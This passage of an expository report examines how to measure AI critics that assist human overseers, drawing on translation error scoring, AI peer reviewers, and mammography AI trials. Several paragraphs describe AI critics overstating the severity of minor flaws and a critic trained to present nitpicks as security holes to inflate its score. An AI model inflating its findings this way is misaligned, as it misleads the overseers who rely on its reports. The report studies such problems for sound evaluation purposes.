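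The number of errors found depends heavily on who marks them. Popov and colleagues' translators spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each translated segment and marked 4.66 errors, while WMT's annotators spent 34 seconds and marked 0.65. The translators found 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators marked, but WMT's annotators found only 21% of the errors the translators marked. An overseer scored against the shorter list could miss most of the errors and still appear to have caught nearly all of them. The mammography section covers variation among raters in more detail.

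### From translations to critiques

Severity weights carry over to critiques if they apply to the errors that a critique catches or misses:

weighted catch rate = total weight of errors caught ÷ total weight of all known errors

Suppose a program has one severe bug with a weight of 5 and four minor bugs with a weight of 1 each. A critique that lists only the severe bug has a plain catch rate of 20% and a weighted catch rate of 56%. For a critique that lists only the four minor bugs, the rates are 80% and 44%. The break-even weight is again 4, so the advice to report a range applies here too.

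False alarms need their own weight, which MQM doesn't provide. Its formula assumes that every error an expert marks is real. This becomes a problem when annotators get help from AI. Almaghout and colleagues describe an experiment by Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan in which annotators marked 1.6 errors per segment with AI help and 0.5 without. Almaghout and colleagues call this an increase in recall, but some of the extra marks may be false alarms, as with the assisted raters in OpenAI's summary experiment.

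A critic can also exaggerate how serious an error is, because it often reports a bug and rates its severity in the same comment. In machine translation, somebody else grades the system's errors. If the score relies on the critic's own grades, a developer could raise it by training the critic to describe nitpicks as security holes. To prevent this, experts should grade the known errors before anyone sees the critiques. When a critic finds a new error, an expert can grade a plain restatement of it.

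This protects the score, but an exaggerated warning may still persuade an overseer to reject a good program over a trivial flaw. That warning counts as correct under ordinary precision because the flaw is real. Researchers would have to compare the critic's severity grades with the experts' grades and report how often the critic's were higher.

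## Scientific peer review: judging criticisms without an answer key

Before a journal publishes a paper, its editor asks a few scientists in the field to criticize the manuscript. The editor is the overseer, and the reviewers are the critics. Nobody has a list of the paper's real flaws, so researchers can't compare AI reviewers with human ones by counting the flaws each group caught. Many have instead checked whether the AI and the humans recommend the same decision, but two reviewers can recommend the same decision for different reasons.

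Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had experts grade criticisms directly. They chose 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals whose human reviews and original manuscripts were public. Three AI models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro) reviewed the same manuscripts, with access to any supplementary files and code. The researchers split the human reviews into separate criticisms, and 45 scientists spent 469 hours grading 2,960 criticisms from people and AI.

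### Three questions in order

For each criticism, an expert answered up to three questions:

1. Is the main point correct and clearly stated? Any slight doubt counted as a no.
2. If so, is it significant? The options were "significant" (it would help improve the paper), "marginally significant" (worth keeping in the review, such as a typo) and "not significant" (better removed).
3. If it is at least marginally significant, does the reviewer support it with enough evidence or reasoning?

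A criticism is "fully positive" if it is correct, gets the top grade for significance and has enough evidence.

Suppose a reviewer of a drug trial complains that a graph has an unlabeled axis and that the trial was too small to support its conclusion. The first complaint is true but trivial, while the second could be decisive, but without a calculation the editor can't tell whether to believe it. A single quality score might give both complaints a middling rating, whereas the three questions show what is wrong with each. A false criticism fails the first question, however important it would be if true. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 faulted an air-quality paper for not correcting a known bias in climate models. The bias is real, but the paper's methods section described a correction for it.

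Because of this order, the percentages for later steps include only the criticisms that passed the earlier steps. The table covers criticisms made by GPT-5.2 and by the human reviewer whom the expert rated best on each paper. It counts a criticism twice if two experts graded it.

| | Top-rated human | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Criticisms graded | 1,139 | 442 |
| Correct | 1,066 (93.6%) | 384 (86.9%) |
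| Significant, among the correct | 570 (53.5%) | 260 (67.7%) |
| Enough evidence, among the significant | 544 (95.4%) | 259 (99.6%) |
| Fully positive, among all graded | 47.8% | 58.6% |

When every paper counts equally, the figures are 48.2% for the top-rated human and 60.0% for GPT-5.2, and the 95% interval for the gap is 3 to 20 points. The other two models did not differ significantly from the top-rated human. A larger share of GPT-5.2's criticisms were incorrect, and its lead comes almost entirely from the second question.

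### Short lists and good averages

Kim and colleagues limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper and told them to report only significant problems. The AI reviews averaged 4.2 criticisms, and the human reviews averaged 8.8. The human reviewers were writing for a journal and had no such limit, and authors usually want to hear about minor errors, such as a mislabeled figure, before publication.

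The composite penalizes reviewers for raising correct but minor criticisms. A marginally significant criticism is by definition worth keeping, but it lowers the fully positive share as much as a false one does. The top-rated human reviewers could therefore have raised their share without offering any more useful criticisms. Leaving out the 166 correct criticisms that experts graded "not significant" would have raised it from 47.8% to 55.9%, and leaving out the 330 marginal ones as well would have raised it to 84.6%.

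On average, an expert grading a paper's reviews found 5.0 fully positive criticisms in the top-rated human's review and about 2.4 in GPT-5.2's. The human reviews also contained about 3.8 more criticisms that were wrong, minor or unsupported. An author would probably still prefer the longer human review, because a minor criticism such as a typo takes seconds to deal with, but an editor with fifty manuscripts might not.

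Kim and colleagues argue that the limit was stricter for the AI reviewers, and that averaging within each paper removes the asymmetry. Averaging does stop papers with very long reviews from dominating the result, but the share for each paper still depends on how many lesser problems a reviewer chooses to mention. Comparing the AI's list with each human's five strongest criticisms would have been fairer.

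It is unclear how much difference this would have made. In a later test with an AI grader, raising the limit from 5 to 15 criticisms increased GPT-5.4's average from 3.6 to 7.4 per paper, and the share that passed rose slightly, from 93.8% to 95.5%. But a rival tool with no limit, running on Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 18.6 criticisms, of which 57.6% passed. In Kim and colleagues' system, with a limit of five, 71.5% of the same model's criticisms passed. The two tools differ in more than the length of their lists, so this is weak evidence that longer lists score worse.

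The experts also gave an overall opinion of each review, and these opinions were less favorable to GPT-5.2 than the composite was. They judged its review to be at least as good as the best human one in 48.6% of cases.

### Minor points presented as major ones

Experts also wrote comments on the AI reviewers' weaknesses. Of 260 such comments, 54 were about ignorance of a field's norms and 46 about excessive or irrelevant demands. For instance, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for omitting details that outsiders would need to reproduce the analysis. The expert agreed that the details were missing, but explained that CERN, the physics laboratory, keeps them internal and doesn't expect authors to publish them.

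These complaints are compatible with the AI reviewers' high marks for significance, because the experts graded how important each point was, not how important the reviewer had made it sound. The AI reviewers were told to raise only major issues, so any minor criticism was overstated. By that standard, GPT-5.2 overstated 124 of its 384 correct criticisms, or 32%. A human reviewer can avoid overstating a typo by listing it under "minor comments".

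### Overlap between critics

A second reviewer is most useful when they notice something the first one missed. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare criticisms of the same paper in pairs, and counted two as overlapping if both were the same objection to the same part of the paper. Pairs from two AI reviewers overlapped 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs from two human reviewers.

These are shares of pairs, so they depend on how long the lists are. If two reviewers make the same four criticisms, 4 of the 16 possible pairs match (25%), but if they make the same nine, 9 of 81 match (11%). Multiplying the share of matching pairs by the length of the other reviewer's list gives the average number of matches per criticism. This is about 0.9 for the AI reviewers (0.209 × 4.2) and 0.3 for the humans (0.034 × 8.8), so the gap is about threefold instead of sixfold.

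The human figure is also very uncertain. GPT-5.4 labeled 6.0% of the human pairs as overlapping, and the researchers corrected this for its mistakes with a standard formula:

true share = (observed share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

They estimated a catch rate of 87.1% and a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, so the correction removed almost half of the apparent overlap. But the false-alarm rate comes from three mistakes on 94 test pairs, and none of those pairs compared two human reviewers. The 95% interval for human overlap runs from 0% to 7.7%, compared with 16.2% to 25.4% for the AI reviewers. The AI reviewers clearly overlap more, but the size of the difference is much less certain.

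One AI reviewer made about 27% of the criticisms that a given human had made. Another human made about as many (26%), but with a list twice as long. Three AI reviewers together made 46%. If each had independently had a 27% chance of making each criticism, together they would have made about 61% (1 − 0.73³). Some of the shortfall is probably because some flaws are easier for everyone to notice. Still, an editor who gets the same criticism from three AI reviewers shouldn't count it as three independent judgments.

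The AI reviewers made some criticisms that no human had made. These were 26% of their total, and experts graded 82% of them as correct and 48% as fully positive.

### How far the experts agreed

Most of the 82 papers had only one expert grader. A second expert graded 27 of them, so 908 criticisms had two sets of grades. The experts agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time, on evidence 88.0% and on significance 59.9%.

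The first figure is less reassuring than it looks because chance alone would produce high agreement. The experts called roughly 89% of the criticisms correct, and two people who applied that label at random, at the same rate, would agree about 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.28 out of 1. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which assumes much less chance agreement when one label dominates and gives 0.82.

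An overseer needs to know whether experts agree about which criticisms are wrong. If both experts rejected similar numbers of criticisms, the published figures imply that when one called a criticism wrong, the other agreed only about 36% of the time. The figure was about 54% for AI-written criticisms and 20% for human-written ones. The AI's mistakes may have been easier to recognize because many were misreadings that anyone could check against the paper.

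GPT-5.2's lead depends on the significance ratings, where the experts agreed least. Random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference between reviewers, but a shared bias could create a false one. The experts had no training session and could tell which criticisms were AI-written, because their grading sheet used labels such as "AI Reviewer 1" and the AI's criticisms came in a fixed format with quotations and comments. Experts skeptical of AI may have graded these criticisms more harshly, or the format may have made them look more important. Rewriting all the criticisms in one style and removing the labels would have reduced both problems.

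Kim and colleagues also tested AI models as replacements for the experts. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with an expert on significance 56.7% of the time, almost as often as a second expert did. They then built a benchmark with an AI grader, which rated 88.9% of GPT-5.2's criticisms fully positive, whereas experts had rated 60.0% that way. Gemini 3.0 Pro's score rose only from 50.2% to 53.4%. The benchmark used 78 of the papers and a newer version of the reviewing software, but these changes seem too small to explain GPT-5.2's 29-point rise. This suggests that an AI grader can agree with experts almost as often as they agree with each other and still favor one critic.

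### Expert judgment in place of ground truth

Some of this disagreement may be unavoidable. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) sorted common review criteria by whether reliable ground truth exists when an editor has to decide. They found that it exists for missing information, exists only in part for technical correctness, and doesn't exist for significance.

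The machine learning conference NeurIPS has measured how much its decisions depend on who reviews the papers. In 2014 its organizers sent about 10% of submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. Two committees accepting papers at random at the usual rate would have disagreed on about 36%. The committees agreed mostly on which papers to reject. Of the 43 papers the first committee accepted, the second accepted only 22. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that a repeat in 2021 found 23% disagreement, and that a new committee would again have rejected about half of the accepted papers. *The Review Lottery* (2026) gets close to this 23% with a simulation that uses ordinary review scores from another conference, so organizers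 may not need duplicate committees to estimate this disagreement.

Cortes and Lawrence divided each reviewer's score into three parts:

score = quality on which reviewers agree + reviewer's general leniency + reviewer's own opinion of this paper

The variance was 1.28 for the opinion reviewers shared, 0.24 for differences in leniency and 1.27 for opinions that other reviewers didn't share. After correction for leniency, about half of the variation in scores came from these unshared opinions. Averaging the scores of three independent reviewers would raise the shared portion of the variance to about 75%, because 1.28 ÷ (1.28 + 1.27/3) ≈ 0.75.

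But reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that picked papers by the number of references would agree perfectly. As an outside check, they compared review scores with citations seven years later. They found no significant correlation among accepted papers (0.05), although rejected papers with lower scores did tend to have fewer citations. Accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect, and citations are a poor measure of correctness. Even co-authors disagree about the quality of their own papers, and NeurIPS's *How do Authors’ Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors’ Perceptions* suggests that the question may have "no objectively right answer".

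In that case, treating the majority view as ground truth can be misleading. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between careless mistakes, real differences of opinion, and the effect of making people choose one answer when they consider several reasonable. Suppose ten experts all think a criticism could fairly be called either significant or marginal, and six happen to choose "significant". For another criticism, six experts think only "significant" is defensible and four think only "marginal" is. Both votes are 6 to 4, but the experts disagree only about the second criticism.

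Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. They also tested AI models that rate the toxicity of online comments. The model that looked best under the usual method performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allows for several reasonable answers.

### TASTE and the limits of expert labels

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to collect expert judgments that other experts would share. Their benchmark, *TASTE*, tests whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher preferred. An AI model wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each proposal. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs, revised their scores and stated how confident they were.

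Researchers' preferences agreed 53% of the time before discussion, about what coin flips would produce, and 49% afterward, so discussion alone doesn't seem to have helped. When Baig and colleagues counted only preferences held with strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after. That filter kept only 65 of 353 comparisons, so the rise could easily be chance.

The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, the correct answer is the preference of one researcher who was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. To estimate how well people would do, Baig and colleagues used scores from other researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that researcher. Excluding ties, these scores favored the correct answer 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, chose the correct answer 60% of the time, and the other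 models were close to chance.

The 77% agreement rate also gives a rough idea of how reliable the labels are. If a right answer exists, and the researchers are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, each must be right about 87% of the time, because 0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77. About 13% of the labels would then be wrong, so even an AI with perfect judgment would score only about 87%. If no right answer exists, a high score would show only that the AI shares these researchers' taste.

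Baig and colleagues also used AI to classify the causes of disagreement in recordings of the discussions. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% a researcher didn't know about earlier work. Discussion can correct both. But 23% of disagreements came from different expectations, such as whether a technique would work in new settings, and 21% from different views on how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count. Careful experts could still disagree about these after discussion. Leaving contested pairs out makes the benchmark more reliable, but it may also remove the kinds of questions an overseer needs the most help with.

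### Survey approval at AAAI-26

AAAI, a large AI conference, tried AI reviewers on real submissions for its 2026 meeting. All 22,977 papers in full review received a clearly labeled AI review and at least two human reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 5,834 responses to an optional survey in which authors and committee members rated the reviews on scales from −2 to 2.

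Respondents rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest lead (0.67 points) on identifying technical errors. They also thought that AI reviews emphasized minor issues more (a difference of 0.38) and contained more technical errors of their own (0.22). Overall, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not.

The survey recorded impressions of whole reviews, and nobody checked whether each reported error was real, so invented errors may have contributed to the AI's largest lead. Kim and colleagues' experts did check. Like the AAAI respondents, they found AI reviewers made more mistakes than good human ones. The two studies differ on minor issues, which made up a smaller share of the AI's criticisms in the expert grading. The five-criticism limit may explain this, since excessive length was a common complaint about the AAAI reviews.

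The respondents may also have been unrepresentative. Only 2,009 responses concerned AI reviews, so at least 91% of those reviews received no rating. Authors favored the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. This may be because the AI reviews gave no score or recommendation, so authors had less reason to resent them than human reviews that argued for rejection.

Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 errors in published papers. Their full system caught 63.9% of them, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt to the same kind of model. The full system caught 76% of the planted errors in technical correctness but only 45% of those concerning a paper's significance. No human reviewers took the same test, so the results can't confirm the survey respondents' view that AI reviews were better at finding errors. The test also didn't count false alarms.

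Of the committee members and reviewers who responded, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not. The survey can't show whether those changes improved the decisions, and there was no comparison group because every paper had an AI review. A future conference could give AI reviews to a random half of its submissions, then count the serious errors found in each half's accepted papers over the following years.

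## Mammography: differences between readers and cancers found later

Radiologists have had computer help reading mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, since 1998, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved computer-aided detection (CAD). The software marks suspicious spots, and a radiologist decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. Unlike journal editors, radiologists can check their decisions against later evidence, because a biopsy can show whether a suspicious spot is cancer and medical records show which women became ill after a clear result.

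### From the laboratory to the clinic

Early studies had radiologists read a selected set of old mammograms with and without the software. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 women whose cancers were found only after a negative screening. With CAD, the catch rate rose from 32% to 42%, and 17 of the 19 radiologists improved. But the false-alarm rate also rose, from 17% to 24%, and it increased for all 19. These rates give a d′ of 0.49 without CAD and 0.51 with it, so nearly all of the gain in the catch rate could have come from radiologists becoming more willing to flag a case as suspicious.

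A later laboratory study, *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system* (2014), found smaller gains. With the system, seven breast specialists caught 84.3% of cancers, up from 81.1%, and 13 trainees caught 78.0%, up from 75.4%. Thirty of the study's 100 sets of images showed cancer, compared with about one in 200 in ordinary screening.

American clinics widely adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) before better evidence was available. The public insurer Medicare began paying more for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*).

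In 2007, a team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, published results from 43 facilities in three states, seven of which had adopted CAD. At those seven, the false-alarm rate rose from 9.8% to 12.8% and biopsies increased by 19.7%, while the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20. The catch rate rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer, so the rise could easily be due to chance. Again d′ hardly changed, from 2.15 to 2.13. Both this study and the laboratory study are consistent with CAD mainly making radiologists call more women back, although the laboratory results had looked good for CAD and these looked bad.

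The study "sparked a firestorm of debate", according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*. That article covered a rival study by the radiologist Gromet, in which CAD helped single readers catch more cancers with only a small increase in callbacks.

Lehman and colleagues then examined 625,625 digital mammograms read by 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009. They adjusted for differences between patients and checked whether results improved after a radiologist's first year with the software.

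| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| False-alarm rate | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| In situ cancers found per 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

CAD users found more in situ cancers, but not more of any other category. In situ cancers have not spread into the surrounding tissue, and some never will.

The 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without CAD caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. Because these are the same radiologists, the difference can't be explained by weaker radiologists using CAD more. One explanation is over-reliance, since Lehman and colleagues cite earlier evidence that radiologists are more likely to overlook a visible cancer when the software hasn't marked it. But this comparison was a subgroup analysis with a wide margin of error, and they advise caution.

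Lehman and colleagues also explain why the promising early results did not hold up in clinics. Many early studies had measured whether the software could mark known cancers, which is the critic's catch rate, not the overseer's. Even on the most optimistic estimate, CAD would help a radiologist find one extra cancer per 1,000 women while putting 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on those women's images. The radiologist would have to act on the one useful mark and dismiss the rest.

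The value of CAD also depends on what it is compared with, because a tool that adds little to one careful radiologist's reading may still replace a second radiologist. Many European programs have two radiologists read every mammogram. The randomized trial *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* concluded that one radiologist with CAD could be an alternative to two without it.

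### Many readers, many cases

Radiologists differ in how much help they get from the same software. In the 2003 study, the relative increase in the catch rate ranged from 11% to 88% among the 17 radiologists who improved. A study with few radiologists may therefore happen to include those who benefit most.

The standard remedy is the multi-reader multi-case design, in which every reader judges every case both with and without help. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, describe the two usual methods of analysis, Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz and Obuchowski–Rockette. Both normally treat the readers as a sample of all similar readers and the cases as a sample of all similar cases. The aim is to predict what would happen with different readers and different patients. With *r* readers, the uncertainty in their average gain comes to

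variance of average gain = (2 ÷ r) × [σ²_TR + σ²_ε − Cov₁ + (r − 1) × (Cov₂ − Cov₃)]

Here σ²_TR is half the variance of the readers' true gains, meaning the gains they would show over a very large number of cases. σ²_ε is the variance of the chance error in one reader's score. The three covariances describe how errors move together because everyone read the same cases: Cov₁ for one reader with and without help, Cov₂ for two readers in the same condition, and Cov₃ for two readers in different conditions. The formula is easier to follow when regrouped into three parts:

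variance of average gain = G ÷ r + E ÷ r + S

- G = 2σ²_TR is how much the true gain varies from reader to reader.
- E = 2(σ²_ε − Cov₁ − Cov₂ + Cov₃) is chance error particular to each reader, such as a lapse of attention.
- S = 2(Cov₂ − Cov₃) is error that all readers share, because the chosen cases happened to suit the help well or badly.

Adding cases reduces E and S but not G. Adding readers reduces G ÷ r and E ÷ r but not S. Hillis and Schartz analyze an example study in which five radiologists read heart scans from 114 patients, displayed in two ways. Their figures imply that S accounted for about 49% of the variance, E ÷ r for 33% and G ÷ r for 19%, so adding patients would have reduced the variance more than adding readers.

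Having too few overseers can also leave the estimate imprecise, however many cases they review. Suppose a critic raises overseers' catch rate by 3 points on average, and their true gains have a standard deviation of 6 points. Even with unlimited cases, the standard error is 6 ÷ √5 = 2.7 points for 5 overseers and 6 ÷ √20 = 1.3 points for 20. The 95% interval runs from −4.4 to 10.4 points with 5 overseers and from 0.2 to 5.8 with 20. If the gains follow a normal curve, about 31% of overseers do worse with the critic, which a developer would want to know before giving the critic to everyone.

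Hillis and Schartz calculated how many cases a study like the one on heart scans would need for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in the area under the curve. This area is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen diseased case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one.

| Readers | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | more than 2,000 |
| 5 | 213 |
| 6 | 170 |
| 8 | 134 |

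Going from three readers to five reduces the number of cases needed by at least 1,787. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, preferably more, for any claim about readers in general. With fewer, researchers can treat the readers as fixed, but their conclusion then applies only to those readers. With seven readers and 148 cases, the chance of detecting the difference is 80% for a claim about all similar readers and 90% for a claim about only those seven.

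Studies of modern AI still use the same methods. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (2026), which used the Obuchowski–Rockette method, found a modest improvement in the area under the curve and shorter reading times, but no significant change in diagnostic accuracy.

### Why pooled ratings look too certain

Readings of the same tumor by 19 radiologists are much less informative than readings of 19 different tumors. The 2003 study nevertheless treated its 589 readings of cancers (31 cancers times 19 radiologists) as independent when testing the change in the catch rate. For example, the software had marked 16 of the 31 cancers, or 52%. An interval based on 31 cancers runs from about 34% to 69%. Counting each cancer 19 times would narrow it to between 48% and 56% without adding any patients.

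Repeated readings by the same person cause a similar problem. In the example with five overseers, suppose each checks 1,000 faulty outputs with the critic and 1,000 without it, and their average catch rate rises from 80% to 83%. The true standard error is at least 2.7 points, so the critic might make the average overseer worse. Treating the verdicts as independent gives a standard error of 0.8 points and an interval of 1.5 to 4.5 points, which makes the improvement look conclusive when it isn't.

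Pooling does not always exaggerate certainty, because it also ignores that the same person judged the same case twice, and this pairing makes a comparison more precise. The two mistakes can partly cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly.

Preference votes have the same weakness. If each rater contributes *m* votes, and votes by the same rater have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the win rate is 1 + (m − 1) × ρ times what it would be with independent votes. CriticGPT's win rate of 62.8% over human critics would have a standard error of 2.3 points with 450 independent votes. If 15 raters had supplied 30 votes each with a correlation of 0.1, the variance would be 3.9 times as large. The 450 votes would then be equivalent to about 115 independent ones, and the 95% confidence interval would run from 54% to 72%. Studies of critics should therefore report the number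 of raters and how many votes each one gave.

The fully crossed design is harder to use for code or research than for X-rays. Radiologists can read an image again after a gap long enough for them to forget it, but a programmer who has spent 50 minutes on a bug will probably remember it. Researchers can instead assign different people to each condition, but this requires more people. In the example by Hillis and Schartz, it would take 20 readers instead of 8 for about the same number of cases.

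### The MASAI trial

Modern AI has done better than the old software. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how the AI-supported version worked:

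1. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.
3. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to look at the image before turning the marks on.
4. Radiologists were told to call back women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Radiologists could see the risk score from the start. The researchers hoped this would make radiologists more lenient with low-risk images and more suspicious of high-risk ones. The old software seems to have made them more suspicious in general, which reduces misses but increases false alarms. A good risk score can reduce both by helping radiologists be suspicious selectively.

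AI-supported screening found 338 cancers and standard screening found 262, a 29% higher detection rate. False alarms were almost equal, at 772 with AI and 765 without, and AI support reduced the number of readings by 44%. Radiologists called back only 38.9% of the women in the AI's highest-risk group, so they did not simply defer to it.

The size of the gain probably depends on how a clinic uses the AI. Hernström and colleagues mention two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, in which adding AI to a single reader increased detection by only 4% to 5% over double reading. *AI breast cancer screening detects 10% more cases* (Pickover, 2026) reports a 10.4% increase in a British trial.

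MASAI included many women but only 16 radiologists, most of them highly experienced. The radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read, so the two groups did not have systematically different readers. But the statistical tests treated each woman as an independent observation and did not account for variation among radiologists, so the reported intervals are probably too narrow for predicting what another 16 radiologists would achieve.

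### Cancers that surface between screenings

A detection rate counts only the cancers that readers found. If a clinic finds 5 cancers per 1,000 women, there may have been 5 to find, or 8. At the time of screening, a missed cancer looks exactly like a correct all-clear, so researchers have to wait and count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due.

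Some interval cancers grow quickly after the screening, and others were present but nearly invisible, so not all of them are reader errors. When researchers looked back at the 31 interval cancers in the 2003 study, they classed only 11 as clear misses. In a randomized trial, fast-growing cancers should be about equally common in both groups, so a difference in interval cancers can still show a difference in oversight.

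*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results after two years of follow-up. There were 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without it, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance that anything below 1.20 would count as no worse than standard screening, so the trial met its main goal.

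MASAI counted fewer interval cancers with AI support, which Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced as "Fewer missed cancer cases". But the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. A trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming a reduction of the size observed. MASAI's findings are still valuable, because cutting the readings by almost half without missing many more cancers would be worthwhile.

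The catch rate did show a significant improvement, from 73.8% to 80.5%. The misses here are the interval cancers:

- with AI support: 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%
- standard screening: 262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8%

The catch rate improved significantly, but the number of interval cancers didn't. This can happen because the catch rate also rises when screening finds more cancers, even if the extra ones would never have been noticed without screening.

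### Harmless cancers

Some cancers grow so slowly that a woman would die of something else without ever noticing them. Finding such a cancer is called overdiagnosis, and it does harm because she may have surgery or radiation for no benefit. An overdiagnosed cancer still counts as a success in the catch rate, and a biopsy can't show that it was overdiagnosed, because the cancer is real.

Suppose AI support had found the same 76 extra cancers but both groups had then had 93 interval cancers. The catch rate would still have risen to 338 ÷ 431, or 78.4%. About 4.6 of the 6.7 points of improvement would have appeared even if AI support had prevented no interval cancers.

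By the end of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other group. Randomization should have made the true numbers similar, and a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Presumably, radiologists in the AI group found some cancers early, and similar ones will be found in the other group at a later screening. The rest of the gap may be overdiagnosis. Commentators on the trial's interim results, quoted by Springer Medicine, had already asked whether the extra in situ cancers were harmless.

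The table combines figures from Hernström and colleagues and Gommers and colleagues to show where the surplus lies. "Aggressive" means invasive subtypes other than luminal A. These aggressive subtypes have a worse outlook and more often appear between screenings. Each cell gives the AI group first.

| Type of cancer | Found at screening | Surfaced later | Total | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
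| Aggressive invasive | 98 vs 77 | 43 vs 59 | 141 vs 136 | 70% vs 57% |
| Other or unclassified invasive | 172 vs 140 | 32 vs 30 | 204 vs 170 | 84% vs 82% |
| In situ | 68 vs 45 | 7 vs 4 | 75 vs 49 | 91% vs 92% |

The two groups had almost the same number of aggressive cancers, so overdiagnosis can't explain much of the rise in that row. Radiologists with AI support seem to have caught more of these cancers, and caught them earlier. This is the trial's best evidence that the AI helped women, although it comes from comparing fairly small subgroups. Nearly all of the AI group's surplus of cancers is in the other two rows, where the number found later didn't fall. Finding some of those extra cancers may spare women a worse cancer in five or ten years, while finding others may only have led to needless treatment.

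Of the 53 extra invasive cancers found at screening, 33 were grade I, which looks the least abnormal under a microscope. But Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, the type most associated with overdiagnosis.

One way around the problem is to count bad outcomes that overdiagnosis cannot inflate. If early detection works, fewer women should end up with large tumors, whoever finds them. Counting both screening and interval cancers, the AI group had 82 invasive tumors over 20 mm and the other group had 96. The difference favors AI but could easily be due to chance. Advanced cancers at later screenings, and eventually deaths, would be stronger evidence. MASAI covered only one round of screening, and the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez noted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that it did not assess long-term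 outcomes. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Live Science, for *'A second set of eyes'*, that the interval cancer rate is a very good stand-in for deaths from breast cancer.

The nearest equivalent of overdiagnosis in AI oversight is a critic that raises its catch rate by reporting nitpicks. A test set with a fixed list of errors, graded for severity in advance, prevents this. Mammography researchers can't make such a list for a screening population, because no one knows which small tumors would have stayed small.

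### Follow-up without a cancer registry

AI researchers have no equivalent of the interval cancer. A dangerous tumor that a radiologist misses usually grows until it causes symptoms, and a doctor who has never seen the original mammogram diagnoses it. Sweden records the diagnosis in a cancer registry, where researchers can match it to the screening. But people may never notice a missed error in AI output, such as a flawed summary of evidence that leads a company to choose the second-best product. If the error does cause trouble, people may blame something else, and usually no record connects the damage to the person who approved the output.

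Software comes closest, because developers sometimes trace a failure back to the change that caused it, as in the benchmarks built from later bug fixes. But tracing failures misses undiscovered security holes and bad design choices that slow everyone down a little.

A partial substitute is to audit a random sample of approved outputs far more thoroughly than the overseer did. Suppose an overseer correctly flags 300 bad outputs and approves 20,000 others, and experts then spend a day on each of 500 randomly chosen approvals and find 5 serious errors. That suggests about 200 misses in all and a catch rate of 60%. Because the audit found only 5 errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 82%. A larger audit would narrow the range. The sample has to be random because experts who recheck only suspicious-looking outputs will tend to skip the errors that fooled the overseer.

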